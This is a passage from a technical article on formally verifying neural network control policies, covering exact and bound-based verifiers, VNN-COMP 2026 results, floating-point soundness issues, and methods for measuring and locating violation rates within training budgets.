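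Clipping greatly reduces the number of regions, but it does not always save time. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, relaxed clipping with an improved ordering cut the number of regions by 64 percent and the time from 281 to 150 seconds. On a benchmark about the stability of neural network controllers, complete clipping cut the number of regions by 96 percent but the time by only 27 percent. On a third benchmark, with networks for databases and video streaming, it halved the number of regions but took almost twice as long.

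Clipping helped most on hard control problems. Zhou and colleagues report in their conference slides that a cartpole controller took 1,602 seconds to verify without clipping and 142 seconds with complete clipping. For a small quadrotor, the verifier timed out after three days without clipping but finished in about 22 hours with complete clipping. On an enlarged version of that task, it finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours.

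### The usual order of attack

Verifiers start with the methods that take the least compute. Li and colleagues recommend first searching for a counterexample with projected gradient descent. The search starts from many points in the box, moves each one in the direction that reduces the margin, and puts any point that leaves the box back on its edge. If a point reaches a margin of 0 or less, the verifier has refuted the property and stops.

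With b = 0.1, a gradient search of the toy policy from d = 0.05, g = 0.5 soon finds a failure, because the margin falls as d grows and the point therefore moves toward the known counterexample at d = 0.2. A search that starts with g below 0 never moves, because both ReLUs are off there and the gradient is 0. These points make up half the box, so the search needs many starting points.

If the search finds no counterexample, the verifier computes one set of bounds over the whole box. If those bounds do not prove the property, it starts branch and bound and continues to look for counterexamples in the smaller regions. If the time limit expires with regions still undecided, it returns "unknown".

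The first two stages, searching for a counterexample and computing bounds, are enough to find most failures, but most proofs also need splitting. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple uses only those two stages, computing its bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN. It took part in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple therefore found about 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs.

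Splitting can make up for poor bounds when a network has few inputs. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while Agate, an early-stage tool that combines plain intervals with input splitting, proved 85.

### Mixed-integer programming

An exact solver describes the network by equations and conditions without approximating the ReLUs. Mixed-integer programming does this with one extra variable δ per unstable neuron, which must be 0 or 1. If the neuron has input z, output y and limits l < 0 < u, the conditions are

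y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ uδ

y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y = z, so the first requires z ≥ 0. When δ = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. So the four conditions together are equivalent to y = ReLU(z). The solver minimises the margin subject to these conditions, the linear equations of each layer and the limits of the box.

The solver first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1. The last two conditions then reduce to y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line from linear relaxation, and the lower bound for the toy policy is again −0.3. The solver then fixes individual δs at 0 or 1 and re-solves the problem, discarding combinations that cannot improve on the best solution so far. For the toy policy it returns the exact minimum, 0.1, and an input that attains it, such as d = 0.2 and g = 0.5.

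Tight limits l and u are important here too. They lower the upper line, and a neuron whose limits don't have opposite signs needs no δ. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World* that many tools therefore run a fast bounding method before the exact solver. α,β-CROWN does this for smaller networks, using limits from α-CROWN.

### Reluplex, Marabou and NeuralSAT

The other exact approach comes from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines a search over logical cases with a solver for arithmetic. Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues applied to ACAS Xu, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs. It treats the input z and output y of each ReLU as separate variables and adds the negated property as a condition. The steps are:

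1. Find values that satisfy all the linear conditions, ignoring the requirement that y = ReLU(z).
2. If every pair happens to satisfy that requirement too, the values describe a real counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose a pair that does not, change z or y so that it does, and adjust the other variables to restore the linear conditions.
4. If the same pair needs repair too often, split into one case with the ReLU on and one with it off.
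5. If every case turns out to be impossible, the property holds.

A counterexample for the toy policy needs 0.3 + y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0, where y₁ = ReLU(g − d) and y₂ = ReLU(g). The solver might start with d = g = y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.3, which satisfies the linear conditions but not y₂ = ReLU(g). Raising g to 0.3 fixes this but violates y₁ = ReLU(g − d), because y₁ should now be 0.3. If the solver raises y₁ to 0.3, y₂ must rise to 0.6, which violates y₂ = ReLU(g) again. After a few rounds, the solver splits on the first ReLU. If it is on, then y₁ = g − d and y₂ = g, so the condition becomes d ≥ 0.3, which the box rules out. If it is off, then g is at most 0.2, so y₂ cannot reach 0.3. Both cases are impossible, so the property holds.

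The benefit comes from step 4, where the solver splits only on the ReLUs that cause trouble. This let Reluplex avoid splitting on many of the 300 ReLUs in each ACAS Xu network. Marabou is its successor. NeuralSAT takes more from the logical side of SMT. When a combination of on and off choices is impossible, it records the conflict as a new rule so that the search never tries that combination again. It checks feasibility with bounds on the network instead of relying on simplex alone.

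### When an exact solver is the better choice

For most networks, branch and bound with linear relaxation is faster than SMT and mixed-integer methods because a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of regions at once. Li and colleagues write that SMT and mixed-integer methods scale poorly because they make little use of such hardware. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, Marabou solved 134 true ACAS Xu properties in 1,342 seconds, while α,β-CROWN without clipping solved 138 in 281 seconds. The Marabou figures come from the 2024 competition report, so different hardware may explain part of the gap.

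But many policies are tiny by these standards. The navigation network with 32 hidden units needs at most 32 binary variables, and usually fewer, since many ReLUs will be stable over a given box. An exact solver is a reasonable first choice at that size, especially without a graphics processor. It is also the natural choice when the exact minimum matters, for example when comparing how close two policies come to breaking a property, because branch and bound normally stops once the lower bound is positive, without finding the true minimum.

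Exact reasoning about cases also helps when the network encodes a hard logic problem. One benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026 turns 100 random 3SAT formulas into ReLU networks, using the same idea as the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the formulas have a solution. NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN and two other tools solved all 100 instances. Some tools that mainly compute sets of reachable outputs found most or all of the counterexamples but proved few of the 50 true properties. NNV proved none and nnenum proved three.

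### Where the tools stand

VNN-COMP gives each tool the same properties, a time limit and hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers scale the results so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. In July 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances, plus six benchmarks in an extended track. In 2025, seven tools finished and the regular track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The scores below are for the regular tracks, where the maximum was 2,400 in 2026 and 1,600 in 2025.

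| Tool | Score 2026 | Instances solved 2026 | Wrong answers 2026 | Score 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 1,566.9 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 1,228.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | 1,430.2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | 796.4 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | 987.2 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 | – |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 | – |
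| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 | – |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 | 740.3 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 | 593.3 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | – |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. The newcomer in second place in 2026, Vibecheck, was the work of two people at Stony Brook University, who had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. It combines linear relaxation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor, and it finished within 3 percent of the winner without a single recorded error. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, so its lead of 65 points is not strong evidence that it is the better tool for a new problem.

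Wrong answers changed the ranking. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 wrong answers on a benchmark about classifying sentences, where it scored nothing despite solving 89 percent of the instances. It would have finished third if it had returned "unknown" in those 86 cases. The count of wrong answers includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so it overstates how often these tools report a false property as proved. For example, a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples contributed to Agate's 955 wrong answers.

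A "holds" verdict scored as correct in the competition is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because for most instances nobody knows the true answer. The organisers accept the verdict unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox earned points for 204 "holds" verdicts that its own author calls unsound, since it samples and optimises inputs without bounding the network. One benchmark tests for wrong "holds" verdicts by using networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on that benchmark. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

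The most relevant results for policies are those on control. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds each. On the benchmark about the stability of a quadrotor controller, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, while no other tool proved any of the 68 true properties. The network in that benchmark has only six inputs and 275 parameters, so even a small network can be hard to verify, and whether a property gets proved can depend on the tool.

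### What rounding does to a proof

All these proofs assume exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because the single-precision format cannot hold 2²⁴ + 1. The result also depends on the order of the operations, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs.

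Rounding can therefore undermine a proof in two ways. The verifier may compute its bounds inaccurately, which it can prevent by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. Or the bounds may be correct for the exact function while the deployed network computes something slightly different, a problem that careful arithmetic inside the verifier does not solve. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, gave an early demonstration by finding inputs that broke robustness guarantees from a complete verifier.

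Szász and colleagues built networks with a backdoor that depends on the machine running them. Part of the network, like the sum above, produces a value that changes with the precision or the order of operations, and that value switches on the harmful behavior. The exact function doesn't contain this behavior, so a verifier that is sound for exact numbers can correctly prove it safe. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

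The best evidence on how much this matters for a network that nobody has tampered with comes from Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He studied a formally verified program that certifies image classifiers by bounding how fast their outputs can change. For three ordinarily trained networks, he found false certificates only for changes to the image of about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. He also searched at the usual sizes of 0.14 to 0.3 and found none.

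He then altered the weights of one network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In single precision, adding such a large number causes rounding errors that are large compared with the neurons' original values. The altered network still classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly, but the search found that 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. For two other networks with similar changes, it refuted 2.5 and 7.9 percent. These figures are lower bounds, because the search can miss failures.

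So rounding is a minor concern when developers have trained and verified the policy themselves, but a serious one when the policy comes from an untrusted source. Rounding also affects how to settle disputes between tools. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. When they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the number of wrong answers rose from 62 to 495, because more counterexamples counted as valid and contradicted other tools' proofs. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample counts as proof of another tool's error only if it breaks the property without any tolerance, on a fixed version of the software that runs the networks.

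Proving a property of the deployed program would require knowing exactly how it computes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX files do not contain enough detail for this, so the few existing studies verify an implementation in a language such as C. An easier approach is to adapt Murray's method, which computes how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region and requires the exact margin to exceed that amount. For a policy, this means proving m > δ instead of m > 0, where δ is a bound on the rounding error in the margin. Single precision has a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per operation, so rounding will not overturn the toy policy's margin of 0.1, but it may overturn one that barely exceeds 0.

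## Measuring how much of a region violates a property

A verifier can stop at its first counterexample, because one is enough to refute the property. Knowing that the property fails may be enough for a developer checking a finished policy. During training, however, almost every policy fails somewhere, so the verifier returns "violated" nearly every time. A training program that receives only this result cannot determine whether its last update made the policy safer.

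The violation rate replaces the verdict with a number, the share of the precondition's volume on which the postcondition fails. If X is the box and m is the margin,

violation rate = volume of {x in X : m(x) ≤ 0} / volume of X

The toy policy's margin is b − min(max(g, 0), d), so for any b between 0 and 0.2 the policy fails where d and g are both at least b. These points form a rectangle with sides 0.2 − b and 1 − b inside a box of area 0.4. The rectangle covers 35.6 percent of the box at b = 0.05, 22.5 percent at b = 0.1 and 10.6 percent at b = 0.15, but the verdict is "violated" in all three cases.

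Corsi and colleagues introduced the violation rate in 2021 and compared it with estimated collisions for six ACAS Xu networks. All six had earned the maximum reward, so they could not be distinguished by reward. As the violation rate on the two turning properties fell from about 50 percent to 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the estimated collision rate fell from 14.2 percent to 9.3, 8.2, 5.0 and 3.7 percent. The sixth network, with the 5 percent violation rate mentioned earlier, had the fewest collisions. They picked these networks from a larger set to spread out the violation rates, so this pattern comes from a small, selected sample.

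In the same study, policies looked surprisingly safe early in training. Corsi and colleagues attributed this to agents that stood still or moved around one spot. Safety later improved along with the success rate, then became unstable and got worse overall in the last stage, as the agents learned shorter and riskier paths.

### Counting boxes with ProVe

ProVe, the program that Corsi and colleagues wrote to compute the rate, splits boxes as branch and bound does but also adds up their volumes:

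1. Compute output bounds for every box on the list.
2. If the bounds show that the postcondition holds on the whole box, count the box as safe and remove it.
3. If they show that the postcondition fails on the whole box, count the box as violating and remove it.
4. Otherwise the box is undecided, so split it along one input and return both parts to the list.
5. Stop when the list is empty or the remaining boxes have reached a minimum width ε.

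At any point, the violating volume gives a lower limit on the rate, and the violating and undecided volumes together give an upper limit. For the toy policy with b = 0.1, three splits narrow the rate as follows:

| Split | What it settles | Share of the box | The rate lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| g at 0 | g ≤ 0 is safe | 50% | 0% and 50% |
| d at 0.1, where g ≥ 0 | d ≤ 0.1 is safe | 25% | 0% and 25% |
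| g at 0.5, where d ≥ 0.1 | g ≥ 0.5 is violating | 12.5% | 12.5% and 25% |

When g ≤ 0, both ReLUs are off and the margin is 0.1. In the second region the margin is at least 0.1 − d, which reaches 0 only on the edge d = 0.1, and an edge has no area. In the third, both ReLUs are on and the margin is 0.1 − d, which is never positive. In the remaining box, with d from 0.1 to 0.2 and g from 0 to 0.5, the policy fails when g is at least 0.1, which is four fifths of the box. The exact rate is therefore 12.5 percent from the third region plus 10 percent from this box, or 22.5 percent.

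These three splits are enough only with linear bounds. The original ProVe used plain intervals, which are easy to compute for many boxes at once on a graphics processor, but with them the same splits show only that the rate is between 0 and 50 percent. Failing boxes that touch the line d = 0.1 also stay undecided however finely ProVe splits them, so it needs the minimum width ε. For a navigation robot, Corsi and colleagues set ε to the precision of the laser sensor. In their later study of adversarial inputs, they describe ProVe as over-approximating the unsafe region, so its figure tends to be slightly too high.

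In 2021, ProVe's parallel processing of boxes more than made up for its looser bounds. ProVe took 1,163 seconds for the 15 standard ACAS Xu properties, while Neurify, which has tighter bounds, took 25,527. ProVe was slower on four of the properties, all of which Neurify finished in under two minutes.

### Counting is harder than deciding

An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the matching problem in the class #P (pronounced "sharp P") is to count the solutions. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that counting a network's counterexamples is #P-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in that class. Their theorem applies to inputs on a finite grid, where the number of failing points is used in place of volume.

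The proof of this result works because the standard translation of a 3SAT formula into a network creates exactly one counterexample for each satisfying assignment. Counting the counterexamples therefore also counts the satisfying assignments, a problem known to be #P-complete since 1979. NP-completeness alone does not imply the result.

Marzari and colleagues describe an exact counter that uses a complete verifier to check whether each box contains a failing point and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the counter splits the box. The number of boxes can grow exponentially, so the count can take exponential time even if each check is instant. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the counter took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

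Approximation is also hard if the error must be small relative to the true count. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) note in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a constant factor unless P = NP. An estimate within a factor of two, for example, must be 0 when there are no counterexamples and positive when there is even one, so it would also solve the yes-or-no problem. An estimate that may be off by one percentage point avoids this difficulty because it does not have to distinguish a rate of 0 from 0.001 percent.

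### Sampling

The simplest estimate of this kind is the sampled violation rate. A program draws n points uniformly from the box, runs the policy on each and computes the share that fail. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share differs from the true rate by ε or more:

probability of an error of at least ε ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

To keep this probability at or below δ, n must be at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For an error of 0.01 at 99 percent confidence, that is ln(200) / 0.0002, or 26,492 points. The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, so the same number of points is enough for any policy. However, making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many points.

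Marchesini and colleagues compared sampling with ProVe on ten policies that they had saved at random moments during training. The figures are averages over the three navigation properties:

| Method | Mean violation rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| ProVe | 76.53% | about 2 min 37 s |
| 100 points | 76.00% | about 0.053 s |
| 1,000 points | 76.13% | about 0.056 s |
| 10,000 points | 76.17% | about 0.060 s |

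With 100 points, sampling was about 3,000 times faster and the average differed by only half a percentage point. But that average covers ten policies and three properties, which cancels much of the random error. For a single policy and property with a rate near 76 percent, an estimate from 100 points has a standard error of about 4 points. Since 10,000 points take almost no extra time, there is little reason to use only 100.

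The 0.36-point gap that remains at 10,000 samples probably comes from ProVe, which tends to over-approximate. If the samples were independent, chance would typically move the average by less than 0.1 of a point. If over-approximation does explain the gap, the quick estimate is the more accurate of the two.

Sampling can give a statistical guarantee about a property but cannot prove it. The 2025 version of the method by Marzari and colleagues includes such a guarantee, which is stronger when no sampled point fails. If a fraction v of the region violated the property, all n sampled points would pass with probability (1 − v)ⁿ, so 459 passing points with no failures are enough to show, at 99 percent confidence, that the violation rate is below 1 percent.

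### CountingProVe

In each repetition, CountingProVe, the approximate counter from *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, cuts the input box s times. For each cut, it samples failing points, splits the box at their median along one input and keeps one side at random. The remaining box is then small enough for an exact counter to measure its failing volume.

A failing point survives each cut with probability 1/2, so multiplying the failing volume left after s cuts by 2ˢ gives the right total on average, even if the cuts divide the failures unevenly. CountingProVe multiplies by 2^(s−β) instead, which lowers the average to 2^(−β) times the true value. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, so one repetition overestimates the rate with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe runs t repetitions and keeps the smallest result, which is too high only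 if every repetition overestimates, and this happens with probability at most 2^(−βt).

Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, which gives a lower limit with at least 99.2 percent confidence. Applying the same method to the safe points gives an upper limit. The proof guarantees that both limits hold together with 98.4 percent confidence, slightly less than the 99 percent that Marzari and colleagues state for the interval.

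Plain sampling is a better way to measure the rate. For one ACAS Xu network and property, CountingProVe took 240 minutes to place the rate between 2.35 and 5.22 percent. Marzari and colleagues later took half a second to estimate the same rate at 2.65 percent from a million random points. By Hoeffding's inequality, that estimate is, with 99 percent confidence, within 0.17 percentage points of the true rate.

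CountingProVe does not help much with very small violation rates either. On five networks that fully satisfy another ACAS Xu property, its upper limits were between 2.26 and 2.88 percent. Corsi and colleagues found it unreliable below about 1 percent and used a formal verifier to check any policy in that range.

### Finding where the policy fails

A developer needs to know where the failures are to retrain the policy on those states or avoid them at runtime, but the violation rate does not show this. ProVe lists the violating boxes along with the rate, but it can be slow. Several newer methods produce such lists faster, with different guarantees.

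ε-ProVe, from *Enumerating Safe Regions*, replaces ProVe's proven bounds with sampled ones. It draws n points in each box, accepts the box as safe if all of them pass, counts it as violating if all of them fail, and splits it otherwise. If more than a share 1 − R of a box fails, all n points pass with probability below Rⁿ. Marzari and colleagues used R = 99.5 percent and n = 3,500, so the chance of wrongly accepting such a box is about 2 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, they can be 99.9 percent confident that no accepted box has more than 0.5 percent failing volume. They checked 252 accepted boxes with ProVe, and only two contained any failures, with rates of 0.03 and 0.05 percent.

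For a navigation policy with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took about a minute to find 545 safe boxes covering 64.7 percent of the precondition. Sampling estimated in 0.6 seconds that 67.6 percent of the precondition was safe, but it produced no boxes.

Repeated halving can break a simple region into many small boxes. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, which learns where to cut instead. RF-ProVe labels random points by running the network and trains a set of randomized decision trees on them. Each tree divides the space into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps those that contain only points with the wanted label. It then draws ln δ / ln R new points in each box and discards the box if any of them has the wrong label. On the toy policy, halving g never produces a cut at exactly 0.1, but a tree that cuts at d =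 0.1 and g = 0.1 describes the whole failing region with one box.

RF-ProVe accepts a box without drawing new points if the box already contains enough training points. This shortcut weakens the program's guarantee because the training points are not an independent test. The tree placed its cuts so that the box would contain only training points with the right label.

Decision trees and sampling can include inputs that do not belong in the region. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using linear relaxation. It can find the unsafe set by looking for inputs on which the forbidden action has the highest score. A linear upper bound on the margin shows where the policy certainly fails, and a linear lower bound shows where it is certainly safe. This gives one approximation inside the unsafe set and another that contains it. PREMAP splits on inputs or neurons to improve both,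 and it chooses the slopes in the relaxation to optimise the volume of the approximation instead of the worst-case bound.

On the toy policy, this extracts more from each split. For g ≥ 0, the upper line for ReLU(g − d) gives

m ≤ (1.6 − g − 5d) / 6

The policy must therefore fail wherever g + 5d is at least 1.6, a triangle that fills 4 percent of the original box. The lower bound is m ≥ 0.1 − d, which limits failures to d ≥ 0.1, or 25 percent of the box. After one split at g = 0, the policy must fail on between 4 and 25 percent of the box, whereas counting whole boxes gives 0 to 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues use such volumes to prove statements like "the policy is safe on at least 99 percent of this box", and they show that their procedure is sound and complete.

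Sampling can also speed up an ordinary verifier. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which uses random inputs to estimate the range of values inside the network, then uses these narrower ranges to tighten the linear bounds. It produced answers, with at least 99 percent confidence, on some difficult competition problems where leading verifiers failed. Its "proved" verdict is not strictly sound, because the true range may extend beyond the sampled one.

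In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare the methods that locate regions. In this table, the percentage is coverage, the share of the target region that the method found:

| Task | Exact | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 6,352 s, 100% | 12.8 s, 90.8% | 0.65 s, 90.5% | 0.3 s, 90.5% |
| Cartpole | – | 32.4 s, 75.5% | 2 s, 76.5% | 4.5 s, 76.8% |
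| Lunar Lander | – | 85.4 s, 75.1% | 12.2 s, 76.5% | 59 s, 75.6% |
| Dubin's rejoin (formation flying) | – | 656 s, 78.7% | 260 s, 85.0% | 66 s, 90.1% |

Covering only 90 percent of the region saves most of the computation time. On VCAS, PREMAP was about 500 times faster than the exact method and still included no wrong inputs. The two probabilistic methods were faster still, with errors of 0.02 to 0.5 percent. RF-ProVe did best on Dubin's rejoin, where it also covered the most, but ε-ProVe was faster on Cartpole and Lunar Lander. The coverage figures are less certain than PREMAP's zero error suggests, because even sound methods normally estimate the size of the full region by sampling, as Marzari and colleagues explain in the RF-ProVe paper.

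### Failures that sampling misses

Sampling works poorly when the failing region is very small. The same formula, (1 − v)ⁿ, gives the chance that every point misses it:

| Failing share | 100 points | 10,000 points | 26,492 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 36.8% | 7.1% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.0% | 97.4% |

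In all these cases, a sampled rate of 0 is still within one percentage point of the true rate, so the Hoeffding guarantee holds, but it does not show whether the policy is safe. Even a small violation rate can matter in use. If a robot makes 10,000 independent decisions spread evenly over a box where 0.01 percent of inputs violate the property, it has a 63 percent chance of making at least one forbidden choice.

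When a policy has many inputs, the region where it fails can easily be a very small share of the input space. Suppose the Turtlebot3 policy, which has 13 inputs, fails only when each input lies in one particular tenth of its interval. The failing share is then 10⁻¹³, and sampling would need about 7 trillion points for an even chance of hitting it. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe can also miss such a region, because they accept a box when all the sampled points agree.

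Trained policies can have small failing regions. Corsi and colleagues tested 25 policies on Jumping World, a grid with random obstacles, for about 120,000 actions each and recorded no collisions. Using ProVe, they still found failing inputs for all five training seeds, with violation rates between 0.05 and 0.09 percent. When they started the policies near those inputs, collision rates rose to between 1.1 and 2.1 percent.

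The small volume of these regions alone does not explain why the tests missed them. If the inputs for all 120,000 actions had been drawn uniformly from the precondition, the chance of missing a region that fills 0.05 percent of it would have been about 1 in 10²⁶. But test episodes do not sample the precondition evenly. Many steps probably had no obstacle nearby, and a trained policy tends to return to familiar states.

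### Whether volume is the right weight

The violation rate weights every part of the box equally, but a robot may spend most of its time in a small part of the box. Weighting each state by how often the policy visits it instead gives the probability that the policy violates the property at a visited state within the precondition.

The two measures can differ widely. In the toy policy with b = 0.1, suppose that 80 percent of visits to the box have g above 0.5, because the robot usually drives toward its goal, and that visits are otherwise spread evenly. The policy then fails on 42.7 percent of visits, nearly twice the violation rate of 22.5 percent. If 80 percent of visits have g below 0 instead, it fails on only 9 percent. The first case shows that the violation rate is not always an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. Corsi and colleagues call it one, which matched their Cartpole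 results, where failures lay in rarely visited states.

When policies have similar violation rates, the differences between those rates may also be a poor guide to which policy is safest. Corsi and colleagues measured violation rates of 1.4 and 2.8 percent for two navigation policies that both collided in about 2 percent of tests. A third policy, with a violation rate of 1.9 percent, collided in about 1 percent. These collision rates are uncertain by roughly a percentage point, so the tests could not have revealed a weak relationship between violation rate and collisions.

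A drawback of weighting by visits is that the distribution of visits depends on the policy. A small update or a different room can send the robot into states it used to avoid, and a measure based on old visits gives those states almost no weight. Volume does not change with the policy, so violation rates based on volume are easier to compare across stages of training.

However, volume depends on how the designer represents the inputs. If the toy robot's sensor reported d² instead of d, the failing distances from 0.1 to 0.2 would fill 75 percent of the sensor's interval instead of 50 percent. The violation rate would rise from 22.5 to 33.75 percent even though the robot behaved the same. Impossible states, such as goals at a negative distance, also distort the rate, because they count toward the volume but the robot never encounters them.

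A developer can compute both measures for the same property by testing points sampled uniformly from the box and, separately, logged states that fall inside it. If many uniform points fail but no logged states do, the failures lie in states that are rare or impossible. If many logged states fail but few uniform points do, the policy keeps returning to a small failing region, which a developer could miss by looking only at the low violation rate.

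## Fitting verification into a training budget

The total cost of verification is the number of checks multiplied by the time per check. For their navigation policies, Marchesini and colleagues measured about 157 seconds per check with ProVe and 0.053 seconds with 100 random points. As an illustration, take a training run of a million steps in which 2 percent of the steps trigger a check:

| Schedule | Checks | Time per check | Total |
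|---|---|---|---|
| ProVe at every trigger | 20,000 | 157 s | about 36 days |
| 100 random points at every trigger | 20,000 | 0.053 s | about 18 minutes |
| ProVe once per epoch | 100 | 157 s | about 4.4 hours |

Suppose training takes ten hours and the developer is willing to spend one more hour on verification. That hour is enough for 22 ProVe checks, or for 20,000 checks that take at most 0.18 seconds each.

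Verification results also go out of date quickly. If PPO updates the policy every 2,000 steps, this run has 500 updates, one every 72 seconds. Checking once per epoch of 10,000 steps covers one policy in five. Training can continue while the verifier runs on a second machine, but PPO will have updated the policy about twice by the time a 157-second check finishes.

### Running fewer checks

Marchesini and colleagues run a check only when the robot's current state falls inside a precondition. This limits the checks to dangerous situations the robot actually encounters, but if it stays away from walls for thousands of steps, nothing tests what it would do near one.

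For hand-written properties, most of the triggered checks are redundant. The violation rate on a fixed box depends on the policy, not on the state that triggered the check, and PPO keeps the policy fixed while it collects experience. The program can therefore measure each property once per update and reuse the result. In the illustration, each policy triggers 40 checks on average. Measuring three properties once per update instead takes at most 1,500 measurements, or about 90 seconds in total with 10,000 points per measurement. This shortcut doesn't work for boxes generated around visited states, because each box is new, or for algorithms that update the policy after every step.

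Full proofs can be limited to checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy. Each proof is just as strong for the saved copy, but it doesn't cover the policies between checkpoints. Checkpoints are worth placing closer together in the last stage of training, when Corsi and colleagues saw safety get worse.

### Making each check faster

Sampling saves the most time, and increasing the number of sampled points from 100 to 10,000 adds only about two minutes over all 20,000 checks. But sampling is not sound, because it can miss small failing regions, so Marchesini and colleagues still ran ProVe on the finished policies.

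A single bounding pass without splitting is still sound but no longer complete. For the toy policy, the best linear bound over the whole box is b − 0.6, so one pass proves the property only if b exceeds 0.6, although 0.2 is enough. A training program that treats "unknown" as a failure would push b up to 0.6 for no benefit. Splitting the box at g = 0 beforehand requires two bounds instead of one but closes the gap completely. A fixed set of splits like this keeps the time per check predictable.

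How often a single pass is enough varies widely. SuperSimple, the competition tool that only searches for counterexamples and computes bounds, gives a measure of this. Ladner and colleagues report these shares of instances solved in 2026:

| Benchmark | Inputs | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 99.3% | 100% |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 784 or 3,072 | 81.7% | 84.4% |
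| ACAS Xu | 5 | 49.5% | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 25.0% | 100% |

The two control benchmarks have the fewest inputs but need splitting the most, probably because their properties cover wide boxes or hold by narrow margins. Policy developers can therefore expect many "unknown" results from a single pass.

Splitting on a graphics processor is much faster than it used to be. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN took about two seconds per ACAS Xu property. At that speed, 20,000 checks would take about 11 hours instead of 36 days. The comparison with ProVe is loose, because the networks differ and α,β-CROWN returns a verdict, whereas ProVe returns a violation rate. Still, a developer should time a current tool before ruling out proofs during training.

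Parallel processing does not weaken the guarantee, but a time limit makes the verifier incomplete. Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that bound-based tools are complete only if they split exhaustively or pass the remaining cases to a linear programming solver.

Starting a verifier also takes time. Ladner and colleagues measured start-up overheads ranging from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. α,β-CROWN took 5.6 seconds, so launching it 20,000 times would take 31 hours for start-up alone. Li and colleagues show how to call it from Python on a network that is already in memory, which should avoid most of this overhead.

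### What makes a check slow

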